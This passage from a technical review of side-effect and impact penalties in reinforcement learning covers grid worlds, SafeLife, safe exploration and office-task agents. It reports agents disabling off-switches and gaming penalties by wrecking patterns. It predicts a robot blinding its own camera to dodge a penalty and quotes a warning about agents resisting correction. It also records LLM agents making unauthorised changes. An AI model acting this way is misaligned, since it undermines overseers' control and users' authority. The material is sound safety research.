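In the five worlds, the agent should avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to somebody. The auxiliary rewards were random numbers, one for each state. The table shows in which worlds each version achieved the best possible outcome.

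| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, full version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ordinary inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Penalty for losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Without planning ahead | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
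| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The starting-state version interfered with the pallet, and the two versions with the ordinary inaction baseline offset the rescue of the vase. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains. The comparison therefore tests these two design choices more than it tests the difference between measuring states and measuring goals.

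The version without planning failed the off-switch test because of a delayed effect. An agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it now seems to change little. With a discount factor of 0.996 and an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1. If the agent compared disabling the switch with being shut down, the penalty would be 250. The full version simulates nine steps and detects the difference, but only because it has a perfect model of its world.

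In the world with the crate, five random auxiliary goals were enough, so the goals did not need to resemble the designer's wishes. Turner and colleagues suggest that abilities are correlated, so an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others. This is plausible for a crate stuck in a corner, which reduces what the agent can do in general, but less clear for a harm that barely changes the agent's abilities, such as reading someone's diary.

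### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to test side effects in a larger and less predictable setting. Its cells live or die on a grid by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. The agent earns reward for creating patterns in marked places or for removing red ones. Fragile green patterns nearby do not affect its reward. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

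To score side effects, the researchers let the world run for 1,000 steps after the agent has finished. For the same length of time, they also run a copy in which the agent never acted. They average the density of each kind of cell over time in both worlds, then measure the least movement needed to turn one average arrangement into the other. Averaging prevents random flicker from counting as damage, which partly answers the objection about chaotic worlds. The score is only for testing, because an agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells rather than to avoid side effects in general.

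Wainwright and Eckersley also trained agents with a simple penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table shows the share of the task each agent completed and the share of the possible side effects it caused, averaged over 100 levels that each agent played ten times.

| Task | λ | Task completed | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, no spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | None present |
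| | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | None present |
| | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | None present |
| Remove patterns, with spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without spawners, a larger weight reduced side effects but worsened task performance. With spawners, a weight of 0.5 led the agent to interfere on a large scale, destroying newly produced yellow patterns to bring the level closer to its starting state. The side effect score for these patterns rose from 0.09, about what random variation alone produces, to 0.91. At a weight of 1.5, the agent did almost nothing. In a third kind of task, where the agent only had to find the exit, a weight of just 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing side effects.

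### A single auxiliary goal

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, whose levels have billions of possible states. An agent could not learn a reward that assigned a random number to each of these states, so the method used one automatically generated auxiliary reward. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A network learned to compress the images from those steps into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward without anyone choosing what it should represent. The agent then spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could collect from each situation, and another 3.9 million learning the actual task with the penalty.

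The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | Higher | 27.8% |
| Create patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 111% | 39% |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |

The gains were large in two tasks and modest in the others. The simple starting-state penalty led to fewer side effects than attainable utility in two of the tasks without spawners, but it also earned less reward. It usually earned no reward in the tasks with spawners.

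These results show that trained agents, which are never perfectly efficient, can avoid side effects without performing worse on the task. Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that this was impossible. The penalty may even have helped the agent learn. But if an agent already follows the best policy for its task reward, a penalty cannot increase that reward.

One auxiliary goal was enough, but the reason is unclear. The paper suggests that destroying patterns reduces the agent's ability to achieve most goals, so the damage would affect almost any goal chosen. Yet agents with four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than those with one, although adding goals had helped in the small grid worlds. Results also depended on how the state was described. When the auxiliary reward was a random combination of image values instead of the compressed number, side effects fell by 48% in the task with spawners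 but only slightly in the other tasks.

The researchers tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, usually eight at a time. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, but even the method's worst setting caused fewer side effects than training without a penalty. The agents could also damage things freely while they were learning, because the penalty only shapes how they eventually behave.

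### Choosing the weight

The agent ignores the penalty if its weight is too small and stops acting if the weight is too large. In the grid worlds of Turner and colleagues, the agent never finishes the task if the weight, λ, exceeds 1. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, after which the agent can achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The scaled penalty is then 1, so the agent's total is 1 − λ. In SafeLife, the agent became more cautious when the final weight rose from 0.1 to 0.5, and it stopped moving at higher values. *RLVP* (2026) reports the extreme case, in which agents trained on a penalty with no reward for the outcome failed at their task in every run.

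Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large penalty weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful, so that the first agent to act is cautious. The SafeLife experiments instead raised the weight gradually during training, because an agent that faces a heavy penalty at the outset may learn to do nothing. A designer could combine the two by raising the weight within each training run and lowering its final value from one run to the next. But if the impact measure penalizes the worst side effect less than a necessary change, no single weight will prevent the first and allow the second.

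In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the weight during use to keep the long-run rate of bad outcomes below a chosen target. Their method requires someone or something to recognise those outcomes.

Nayebi replaces the single weight with a strict order of priorities. The agent's five objectives are, in order, deferring to humans, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having low impact and doing the task. The gaps between the weights are so large that no amount of task reward can make up for violating a higher objective. Nayebi proves that the best policies in a simplified one-round game cause no impact by this measure. With learned approximations, the probability of a violation stays below a limit proportional to their errors. A strict order removes the need to tune the weight, but it seems to give up the trade-off that allowed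 an agent to cause some impact when the task required it.

The same work extends attainable utility to agents that can't see the whole state, a case the SafeLife experiments left open:

d = (1/n) Σ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

Here uᵢ is the value of a state for auxiliary goal i, and b and b′ are the agent's beliefs about the state before and after its action. Because the formula compares beliefs, an agent might register an impact when it has merely learned something.

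### Unauthorised actions instead of deviations

Recent work on language-model agents often avoids baselines. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes a system that classifies each operation in advance as reversible or irreversible. It holds reversible changes in a buffer, where it can cancel them, and sends irreversible ones, such as emails, through a stricter procedure. This takes far less computation than calculating reachability, but it covers only operations that someone has classified correctly.

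*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts side effects as changes that the user did not authorise. Its test contains 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers list the permitted changes, and a program subtracts them from the changes the agent actually made:

side effects = changes made − (changes the user authorised + routine bookkeeping)

The minus sign removes the permitted items from the set. In one task, a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage. If the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket, the comment counts as a side effect.

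Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted every task. They made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that counted as successful. The rate for individual models ranged from 5.5% to 25.9% and had little relation to how often they succeeded. Much of the total came from 45 ambiguous requests, such as forwarding an email when two match the description. The agent should have asked which one the user meant, and any change it made before asking counted as unauthorised. These tasks were automatically counted as successful because they had no outcome to check. Among successful runs on the unambiguous tasks, the rate was 4.1%.

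This method needs no definition of inaction, no distance between states and no weight. It also gives a clear answer where an impact measure would struggle, such as when an agent adds an extra comment to a ticket, which barely changes what anyone can do later. However, someone has to write out the permissions for every task, which is the kind of work impact measures were supposed to avoid. The score also measures only whether the agent exceeded its permissions, so it counts a harmless extra comment as a side effect but not an authorised email that ruins a business deal.

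## Applying an impact penalty to an agent rewarded for novelty

An impact penalty suits an agent whose task requires only a few changes, because it discourages changes the task doesn't require. A reward for novelty encourages change in general, so the penalty works against the reward.

Some intrinsic rewards make this conflict explicit. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, reward an agent for changing its own description of the world:

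r = ‖φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)‖ / √N(sₜ₊₁)

Here φ is a learned list of features describing what the agent's actions can influence. N counts visits to the new state within the episode, which stops the agent from collecting reward by going back and forth between two states. *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021) favours rare changes and gives little reward for actions that change nothing, such as bumping into a wall. In *Focus on Impact* (2021), Bigazzi, Landi and colleagues trained a robot to explore indoor spaces using only a reward for change, then deployed it in the real world.

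Suppose a designer subtracts an impact penalty that uses the same distance between features. In a room where nothing moves by itself, the stepwise baseline is the previous state, so on a first visit the agent receives

‖Δφ‖ − λ‖Δφ‖ = (1 − λ)‖Δφ‖

The agent explores for a smaller reward if the penalty weight λ is below 1 and does best by standing still if λ is above 1, so no weight makes it explore carefully. This is an inference from the two formulas, not a published result. It suggests that the penalty has to depend on something other than the amount of change, such as what the agent can still reach or achieve. For example, moving a chair changes the room a lot, but the agent can still do almost everything it could do before.

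*Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) proposes subtracting a penalty for irreversible changes from a reward that may include an exploration bonus. However, there seems to be no published test of relative reachability or attainable utility preservation on an agent with only a novelty reward. Most conclusions about combining an impact penalty with a novelty reward therefore have to be inferred from work on agents with tasks.

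### Keeping future tasks achievable

The future-tasks method of Krakovna and colleagues comes closest to the purpose of reward-free training. They treat the agent's current task as the first of two. The second is unknown, and the environment does not reset in between, so a vase broken during the first task stays broken. During the first task, the agent receives an additional reward for how well it could do on the second:

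r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s), where Vᵢ(s) = E[γᴺ]

Each future task i is to reach one particular state, F(i) is the probability of that task, and N is the number of steps the best policy needs to reach that state from s. The weight β sets the importance of future tasks. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, because 1 − γ represents the chance that the task ends at any given step. Krakovna and colleagues make every state an equally likely goal, so the designer does not have to list side effects. A reversibility test is the special case in which the only future task is to return to the starting state.

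With this reward alone, the agent would interfere, for instance by taking away food that a person is about to eat. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this with a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. They imagine a reference agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start and is now in state s′. A future task counts as complete only when both agents have reached its goal:

Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(N, N′)]

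N′ is the number of steps the reference agent needs to complete the task. If the person would have eaten the food anyway, the reference agent cannot complete a task that requires it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the food. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, no policy earns more of this additional reward than the baseline policy.

Random events make the comparison harder. Suppose a person comes in and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere when that happens, but it should avoid breaking the vase when the person would have left it intact. The correct baseline therefore depends on what the person would have done this time, and Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to determine that outside a simulator.

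The method was tested in the sushi and box worlds, in a world with a vase on the shortest path, and in two puzzles where boxes stand between the agent and some coins. The table shows the average number of interferences or side effects per episode at the end of training.

| Additional reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
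| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Learned approximation, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Learned approximation, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The baseline removed almost all the interference without adding side effects. The learned approximation was less reliable, but it was the only version of the method that could handle the largest puzzle.

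Two features of the method do not apply to an agent without a task. Krakovna and colleagues set β to the highest value that still let the agent complete its task, but a purely curious agent has no task to test β against. They also assume that the agent should depart from the baseline policy only to complete its task, so everything a robot does in reward-free training would count as interference. To avoid this, a designer would have to treat exploration itself as the current task.

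Planning research uses a similar idea. In *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot has to move block A to a red region. A short-sighted planner first puts another block in a blue region, where it gets in the way of the next task. A planner that estimates the effort future tasks will take puts that block elsewhere, with slightly more effort. *Courteous Anticipation* (2026) criticizes such planners for considering only the same robot's future tasks, although other robots may share the space.

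### Acting before the goal is known

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, treat avoiding side effects as the problem of acting well while the true goal is still unknown. A person reveals the goal at some later step, and the agent cannot make this happen sooner or learn anything about the goal beforehand. One of their examples is a driver between customers, who should wait where many likely trips could begin.

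If the agent has a fixed chance p of learning the goal at each step, its best policy until then maximises

R′(s) = (1 − p) R̄(s) + p E[V_R(s)]

with the discount factor (1 − p)γ. R̄(s) is the average reward of state s over all the goals the agent considers possible. E[V_R(s)] is the average, over the same goals, of the most it could collect from s once it knows the goal. Turner and colleagues describe the future-tasks method as approximately a special case, in which each goal is to reach one state.

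This closely resembles reward-free training followed by a later task. If every state has the same average reward, the agent has no provisional task. Turner and colleagues prove that in this case, only its ability to achieve the eventual goal matters.

The main difference is that in the theory, the agent has nothing to learn about its environment. V_R is the value of the best possible policy, so an agent that could follow that policy would go to a convenient spot and wait. A robot in reward-free training needs practice because it does not yet know how to achieve anything. To describe this robot, the second term would have to be the value it could achieve with what it has learned so far. That value could also rise when the robot broke a vase and learned from it.

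The theory also assumes that the later task begins where the earlier behaviour ended. If a designer trains a robot in a pen and then moves it to a house, damage to the pen no longer matters for the robot's tasks, but damage to its camera still does because the robot takes the camera along.

Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that maximises its own abilities may prevent people from correcting it, or wander too far away for anyone to reach. A purely curious agent with a large reward for future tasks could do the same.

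Turner and colleagues tested their criterion in two small grid worlds, one with a crate that can get stuck and one with a person the agent may bump into. They compared agents with and without an attainable utility penalty, and revealed the true goal after ten steps. Across 1,000 random goals, the penalised agent did better on 78% in the crate world but only 49% in the other. They are unsure why the results differ. A likely reason is that a stuck crate rules out many later goals, whereas bumping into a person rules out few. If so, a penalty based on the agent's abilities should protect a camera better than it protects bystanders.

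### How a penalty would score a broken camera

The four-by-four room with one box has 240 possible arrangements of box and robot. The camera can be working or broken, which makes 480 states. Suppose the robot can break the camera but not repair it. With a working camera, it can reach any arrangement that the box's position allows. With a broken camera, it reaches any arrangement other than its present one with probability 0.2, an invented figure. The table shows how relative reachability would score breaking the camera while the box is in the middle of the room.

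| What the states include | What the policy knows | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Room and camera | The full state | 0.5 |
| Room and camera | Only what the sensors register | About 0.9 |
| Room only | The full state | 0 |
| Room only | Only what the sensors register | About 0.8 |

In the first row, the robot loses the 240 states in which the camera works, half of the total. In the third row it loses nothing, because a policy that is given the box's location does not need a camera. If the calculation limits the policy to what the sensors register, losing the camera also makes the robot worse at arranging the room. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) describes the same separation formally, with an agent that sometimes fails to detect its current state. The agent's goals concern the real state but its policy depends on observations, so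 it may achieve a goal without detecting that it has.

Pushing the box against a wall scores 0.75 in every row. A penalty that includes the camera but assumes full knowledge of the state would therefore be larger for a stuck box than for permanent blindness.

Physical robots do not have a complete list of true states, so a designer might compute the penalty from camera images, much as the SafeLife experiments in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* used the agent's observations. If the network that estimates attainable reward has learned that a blow to the lens leads to black images, it can predict the loss of reward and penalise the blow. Otherwise, the blow may receive the same penalty as any other arm movement.

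Once the camera has gone black, the image is the same whether the agent acts or does nothing. If the network takes only the current image as input and the penalty uses a stepwise baseline, the penalty is then close to zero whatever the arm does to the room. If the camera produces static instead, the penalty is harder to predict because the images are unlike those the network was trained on.

This kind of penalty can give the robot a reason to break its camera. Suppose ordinary play incurs a penalty of 0.3 per step. Over 100 steps, a robot whose camera shows only black would avoid a total penalty of 30, and it could knock over vases without further penalty. Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that disabled its vision to avoid seeing a mess, and that robot would gain in the same way.

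This failure is a prediction from the formulas. Turner's 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, noted that nobody had yet evaluated attainable utility preservation where the agent sees only part of the state. Nayebi's later version, which compares beliefs about the state, might detect the damage if those beliefs include the camera's condition. The robot would need evidence about that condition, which it could get by regularly checking whether the camera still shows a known pattern on the robot's gripper.

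### Novelty rewards fade and penalties do not

Raileanu and Rocktäschel point out that rewards based on prediction error and random network distillation fade towards zero as the agent learns. An impact penalty does not fade, because the tenth vase the agent breaks is as hard to mend as the first.

Suppose the robot is in a room with many vases. It receives a reward of 1/√n for breaking the nth vase and a penalty of 0.55 for each one it breaks. The rewards for the first four are 1, 0.71, 0.58 and 0.5, so the robot breaks three vases before the penalty exceeds the reward. A penalty above 1 would stop the robot from breaking any, but it would also discourage other actions that are just as novel and have the same effect on what the robot can reach.

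Common ways of adjusting weights during training could make this worse. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an intrinsic reward whose weight can shrink over time, and the SafeLife experiments gradually raised the penalty's weight. Using both would make the penalty weakest at the start of training, when novelty is most rewarded. Tying the penalty's weight to the average novelty reward would keep the two in better balance.

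The prediction-error reward for static never fades, which complicates any such schedule. As the reward for playing with blocks fades, the penalty may suppress the play but still be too small to outweigh the reward for endless static.

Another option is an intrinsic reward that does not fade. *Learning to Solve Tasks with Exploring Prior Behaviours* (2023) combines an ordinary curiosity reward with a lasting reward for large changes. That would make the balance with an impact penalty more stable, but it brings back the direct conflict between rewarding change and penalising it.

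### Estimating a loss before it happens

The agent also needs experience before it can estimate what an action will make impossible. In the SafeLife experiments, the penalty took effect only after 1.1 million steps. A robot that acts 20 times a second would act for about 15 hours without the penalty.

Even then, the estimate may not account for damage to the camera. The robot has to spend time without sight to learn from experience that blindness makes later goals harder. A simulator or a temporary lens cover can provide that experience, but the robot won't learn from the cover which movements would break the lens.

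People can supply some of the missing information. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a person resets the environment when the agent needs help and labels which of its recent states were irreversible. Because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, the method can find the first one by binary search, which takes about ten labels for a record of 1,000 steps. In irreversible states, the agent then receives a constant reward lower than any the environment gives.

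The constant reward could help a curious robot because it would replace the novelty reward for static from a broken camera, rather than compete with it. The robot would then gain no novelty reward by breaking its camera. However, the labels come after the first accident, so someone would still have to replace that camera.

### Protecting the lens without preventing play

In the earlier example with invented numbers, a robot that sought unpredictability expected 400 bits over 100 steps if it broke its camera at the start, and 100 if it did not. A penalty applied once must exceed 300 bits to deter it. Breaking the camera scores 0.9, so λ must be above about 333. Pushing the box against a wall scores 0.75, so the penalty for that would be about 250 bits. This is more than the 100 bits the robot expects from all 100 steps with a working camera, so it would have to keep the box away from the walls.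 Applying the penalty at every later step would allow a smaller λ, but the total penalty for an early push would be about the same.

The robot that sought information gained at most 0.8 bits by breaking its camera on the last step. A λ of 0.9 is enough to deter this, and the penalty for pushing the box against the wall is then about 0.68 bits. The push is still worthwhile if the robot learns more than that from it. By this calculation, a better intrinsic reward reduces the need for a strong penalty.

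The nearest experiment used a penalty for force instead of an impact measure with a baseline. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a five-fingered robot hand to explore a block gently. The penalty depended on m, the sudden increase in force at a fingertip:

penalty = −(1 − a(m)) · m, where a(m) = 1/(1 + e²⁽ᵐ⁻²⁾)

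The penalty is about 0.12 for a sudden increase of 1 newton and almost 5 for an increase of 5 newtons, so the hand can touch things lightly with little penalty.

In simulation without a task, a hand that was curious about its own movements and surroundings typically reached peak force increases of 5 to 15 newtons per trial. Adding the penalty reduced the peaks to between 0 and 5 newtons, but the hand then mostly tried out interesting postures and rarely touched the block. When Huang and colleagues gave the hand the task of pressing the block, with the penalty but without curiosity, it learned to avoid contact altogether.

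Huang and colleagues obtained more gentle contact by rewarding the hand when a second network wrongly predicted the impact penalty for an action. They reduced this reward as the penalty grew, because otherwise a hard blow would have been worthwhile whenever its penalty was unpredictable enough. In simulation, the hand learned to press the block gently about as fast as a hand without any penalty learned to press it. The method also did best on a physical hand, in three training runs per condition.

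The same approach might let a robot learn about light contact near its camera without rewarding it for a hard knock. But the approach relies on damage increasing gradually with force. A loose cable could fail after a light touch that had been harmless many times before, and a penalty for force would be no higher for that touch than for the earlier ones.

### Using value functions the agent already has

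Estimation may be less difficult for an agent that sets its own goals, because it already learns the values an impact measure needs. To practise many goals, the agent estimates how well it can achieve each one from its current state. Attainable utility preservation could use those estimates as its auxiliary values instead of training separate networks.

Forward-backward representations take this further. An agent without extrinsic reward learns F, which describes where each policy leads, and B, which describes the states it might reach. As *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the optimal value for any bounded reward function r can in theory be recovered as

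Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z)ᵀz, where z = E[B(s) r(s)]

Once the agent has learned F and B, adding an auxiliary goal takes only an average and a multiplication. *BFM-Zero* (2025) applies this approach to humanoid robots, combining reward-free practice in a simulator with unlabelled recordings of movement. The trained model can attempt many tasks without further training.

This reply is convincing about how much computation is needed but less convincing about accuracy. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) examines whether forward-backward training converges in practice. Krakovna and colleagues tested a learned approximation that also combined two networks, one for the current state and one for the goal, and their agent still caused an average of 0.12 side effects per episode in the simple vase world.

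Better exploration could improve the estimates but also lead to the damage they are meant to prevent. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) collects the experience that should most reduce uncertainty about where the best policies lead. A robot that has never broken its camera may be very uncertain about what it could do afterwards, so this rule could favour breaking the camera.

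The way an agent selects its goals can also leave a gap in the penalty. The robot achieves the goal "keep the camera working" at every step until the camera breaks. A method that prefers goals of intermediate difficulty would discard this goal as too easy, so the robot might never learn a value for it. Goals such as "make the camera show the red block beside the door" protect the camera indirectly, because the robot can achieve almost none of them with a black image. A designer could also add "keep the camera working" to the auxiliary goals by hand, whether or not the robot chooses to practise it.

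## Safety limits, human preferences and mentors

An impact penalty relies on the agent to work out which changes are harmful. A designer can also define what the agent must not do, ask people to judge its behaviour, or let a mentor do the exploring. These methods differ in how much the designer has to foresee. To set a limit on damage, the designer must first define damage, whereas a mentor may avoid it without thinking about it beforehand.

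### Limits on cost

The four-legged robot of Grillotti and colleagues learned its gaits under such a limit. Their method, URSA, describes each skill by z, a pair of numbers that summarises the robot's average posture. For every z, the robot tries to solve a constrained problem:

maximise V(s, z) subject to ‖(1 − γ)ψ(s, z) − z‖ ≤ δ and C(s, z) ≤ 0

V is the expected reward from state s. The robot earns reward mainly by moving forward. ψ is the expected discounted sum of its posture features, so the condition on ψ keeps the robot within a tolerance δ of the skill it is meant to perform. C is the expected discounted cost, which must stay at or below zero for every skill. The designer defines the cost so that it is at or below zero only in safe states.

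URSA keeps the robot's skills diverse with a store of 4,096 entries, each recording the features of a safe posture the robot has been in. When the robot produces a new entry, URSA adds it and deletes whichever entry lies closest to another, so the entries gradually spread out. The robot then practises skills that lie near the stored entries. Unsafe postures never enter the store, so the robot does not set out to practise falling. Grillotti and colleagues concede that no reward encourages diversity and that the robot may miss useful behaviours it has never come across. Keeping to skills near the stored entries probably also makes the robot less likely to seek out danger than one with a novelty reward.

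For the walking skills, a state is safe if its uprightness score r is above 0.7. The cost of each step is 0.7 − r. This weakens the limit because the cost is negative when the robot is properly upright, so upright steps can offset falls. If the score runs from 0 to 1, a perfectly upright step costs −0.3 and a step with a score of 0 costs 0.7. A robot that spent 30% of its time at a score of 0 and the rest perfectly upright would have an average cost of zero, so it could roughly satisfy the limit. In a steering experiment, Grillotti and colleagues set negative costs to zero, so good posture could not make up for a fall.

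The robot learned mostly from imagined 15-step futures generated by a learned model. This reduces the number of real falls. In simulation, URSA's gaits covered a range of average joint angles four times as wide as the comparison methods' gaits did. Grillotti and colleagues do not report how often the robot fell, so their results do not show how well the limit worked.

Training can also fail to keep an agent within a limit. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to walk with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two standard methods for learning under a limit, and allowed an average of 0.05 falls per episode. Both methods kept HalfCheetah, a simple robot that moves in a plane, within the limit, but neither did so for a four-legged "ant" or a Unitree Go1. With CPO, the Go1 ended with 0.96 falls per episode and fell 37,364 times during training, more than twice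 as often as with PPO, a standard learning algorithm without any limit.

Even a safety limit that works protects a sensor only if someone thought to include that sensor. A robot with URSA's limit could stay upright while scraping a front-facing camera along a wall, and its cost would still be at its minimum. A designer who anticipates this can add the force on the camera housing to the cost.

### Entering only places that seem safe

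A designer may know what counts as dangerous but not where the danger is. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, assume that every state has a danger level, that the robot can measure this level where it is, and that the designer knows the highest acceptable value. A Gaussian process, a statistical model, then predicts the danger in unvisited states from nearby measurements and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. In its simplest form, the rule for entering a state is

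predicted danger + β × uncertainty ≤ threshold

where β sets how cautious the robot is. Suppose the threshold is 4, the predicted danger is 2.5 and the uncertainty is 1. With β = 2 the total is 4.5, so the robot stays out and takes more measurements nearby. With β = 1.45, the lowest value that Shinde and colleagues allow, the total is 3.95 and the robot goes in.

The method extends earlier work by accounting for movements that go wrong. A rover may skid, so the method checks the other states where a move could end as well as the intended one. In the version for grids, the robot must also be able to return to its starting area without passing through unsafe states. The version for continuous spaces does not guarantee a way back, so the robot can get stuck.

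The table compares the method with an earlier one that assumes every move succeeds. A run could also end without reaching either the goal or an unsafe state.

| Simulated test | Method | Reached the goal safely | Entered an unsafe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover on a grid, 80 runs | Earlier method | 35% | 65% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Rover in continuous space, 425 runs | Earlier method | 41.8% | 49.8% |
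| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| | The same, lowering β when stuck | 88.5% | 9.9% |
| Arm among containers, 55 runs | Earlier method | 36.4% | 50.9% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, assuming less randomness | 81.8% | 3.6% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, assuming more randomness | 76.4% | 0% |

On the grid, the rover moved as intended only 35% of the time and otherwise slid diagonally. In the container test, an arm had to reach the far side of a table by pushing aside objects that looked identical but differed in weight and balance. Tilting one by more than 18 degrees counted as unsafe. Shinde and colleagues also ran this test with a real arm and crisp cans filled with rocks and foam. The arm crossed the table safely in both an easy and a hard arrangement, while an arm that went straight for the goal knocked cans over.

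Designers chose the goals for these robots, but a curious robot could use the same rule by choosing the most novel state among those that pass the test. It would still depend on accurate readings, because the method assumes that the robot observes the full state. With the real arm, a camera measured how far the cans tilted. If the arm had knocked that camera out of position, its safety estimates could have been based on wrong readings. The danger level covered only the cans, so it would not have discouraged such a collision.

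Grillotti and colleagues suggest learning the safety boundary from data instead of writing it by hand, but the data then have to include violations. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) train a robot on examples that reach the goal and examples that deliberately break the rules. They use skill discovery to produce both kinds of example without a hand-written controller.

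Too few examples can make the robot too cautious. In a simulated task of steering around a block, the robot never reached the goal when it had learned from fewer than 125 examples. Each failure shrank the region it classified as safe, until it stayed at the start. Quessy and colleagues fixed this by deleting recent episodes from the robot's data after a run of poor results, and 25 examples were then enough. To learn a camera's safety boundary this way, a robot would need examples of cameras breaking. A simulator that models breakage can supply them cheaply, but a laboratory would have to break real cameras.

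### Handing control to a recovery policy

Daneshmand and colleagues also tested their own method, in which a separate recovery controller takes over before the robot falls. The designer defines a safe region by limiting how far the robot's height and tilt may differ from normal standing. When the robot leaves this region, the recovery controller returns it to a standing position. The region starts small and grows during training.

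This complicates learning, because part of each episode is the work of the recovery controller. If the robot learned from those actions as though they were its own, its updates would be biased. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore calculate the direction of each update as

E[ (Σₜ 1(sₜ is in the safe region) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)) × total reward ]

The factor 1(…) is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, so only the robot's own actions count. On average, this provably gives the correct direction for improving the robot and controller as a pair. Another term makes the robot imitate the controller, but only in successful recoveries.

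The table shows the average number of falls during training over ten runs.

| Simulated robot | PPO | SafeExplorer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15.3 | 255 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times |
| Unitree Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times |

SafeExplorer also matched or exceeded PPO's final reward. The reductions depend on already having a recovery controller, and Daneshmand and colleagues had to train one for each robot. The ant's controller was the least reliable, with 8.7% of its interventions ending in a fall. Even so, the ant learned to walk well and kept much of its skill when the researchers switched the controller off. They have not tested the method on a physical robot, where 830 falls might still be too many.

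Their robots earn no reward while the recovery controller is active. For a curious robot, this rule would remove the novelty reward for being outside the safe region, which might discourage behaviour like the "dancing with skulls" in Montezuma's Revenge. But recovery works only if there is a warning before the damage, such as a tilt before a fall, and a loose camera cable may give none.

### Videos of wanted and unwanted behaviour

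People can often recognise bad behaviour more easily than they can define it. DoDont, the method of Kim and colleagues, learns from a few short videos of each kind. A network learns to tell from two successive states whether they come from a wanted or an unwanted video. Its output, p̂, is close to 1 for wanted behaviour and close to 0 for unwanted behaviour. The robot then practises skills with the reward

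r = p̂(s, s′) × (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

where φ is a learned description of the state. The second factor is METRA's reward, which is larger the farther the robot travels in the direction that z specifies. If a step earns 0.8 from METRA, for example, it earns 0.76 when p̂ is 0.95 and only 0.04 when p̂ is 0.05. Kim and colleagues also tried adding the two signals, but none of the weights they tested worked as well as multiplication.

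Each test used four wanted and four unwanted videos. When the wanted videos showed running and the unwanted ones showed rolling or flipping, both the Cheetah and the Quadruped learned to run and largely avoided the unwanted movements. The paper reports these results as rewards and coverage, not as the share of skills that were unsafe.

Avoiding unsafe movements did not have to reduce diversity. When the researchers used videos of random movement as the unwanted examples, the Quadruped ran in every direction, although the videos showed only a few directions. It also covered more ground than with METRA alone, because it ran instead of rolling. One video of each kind was enough for it to imitate running. Without any unwanted examples, the robot performed badly at first and took much longer to improve.

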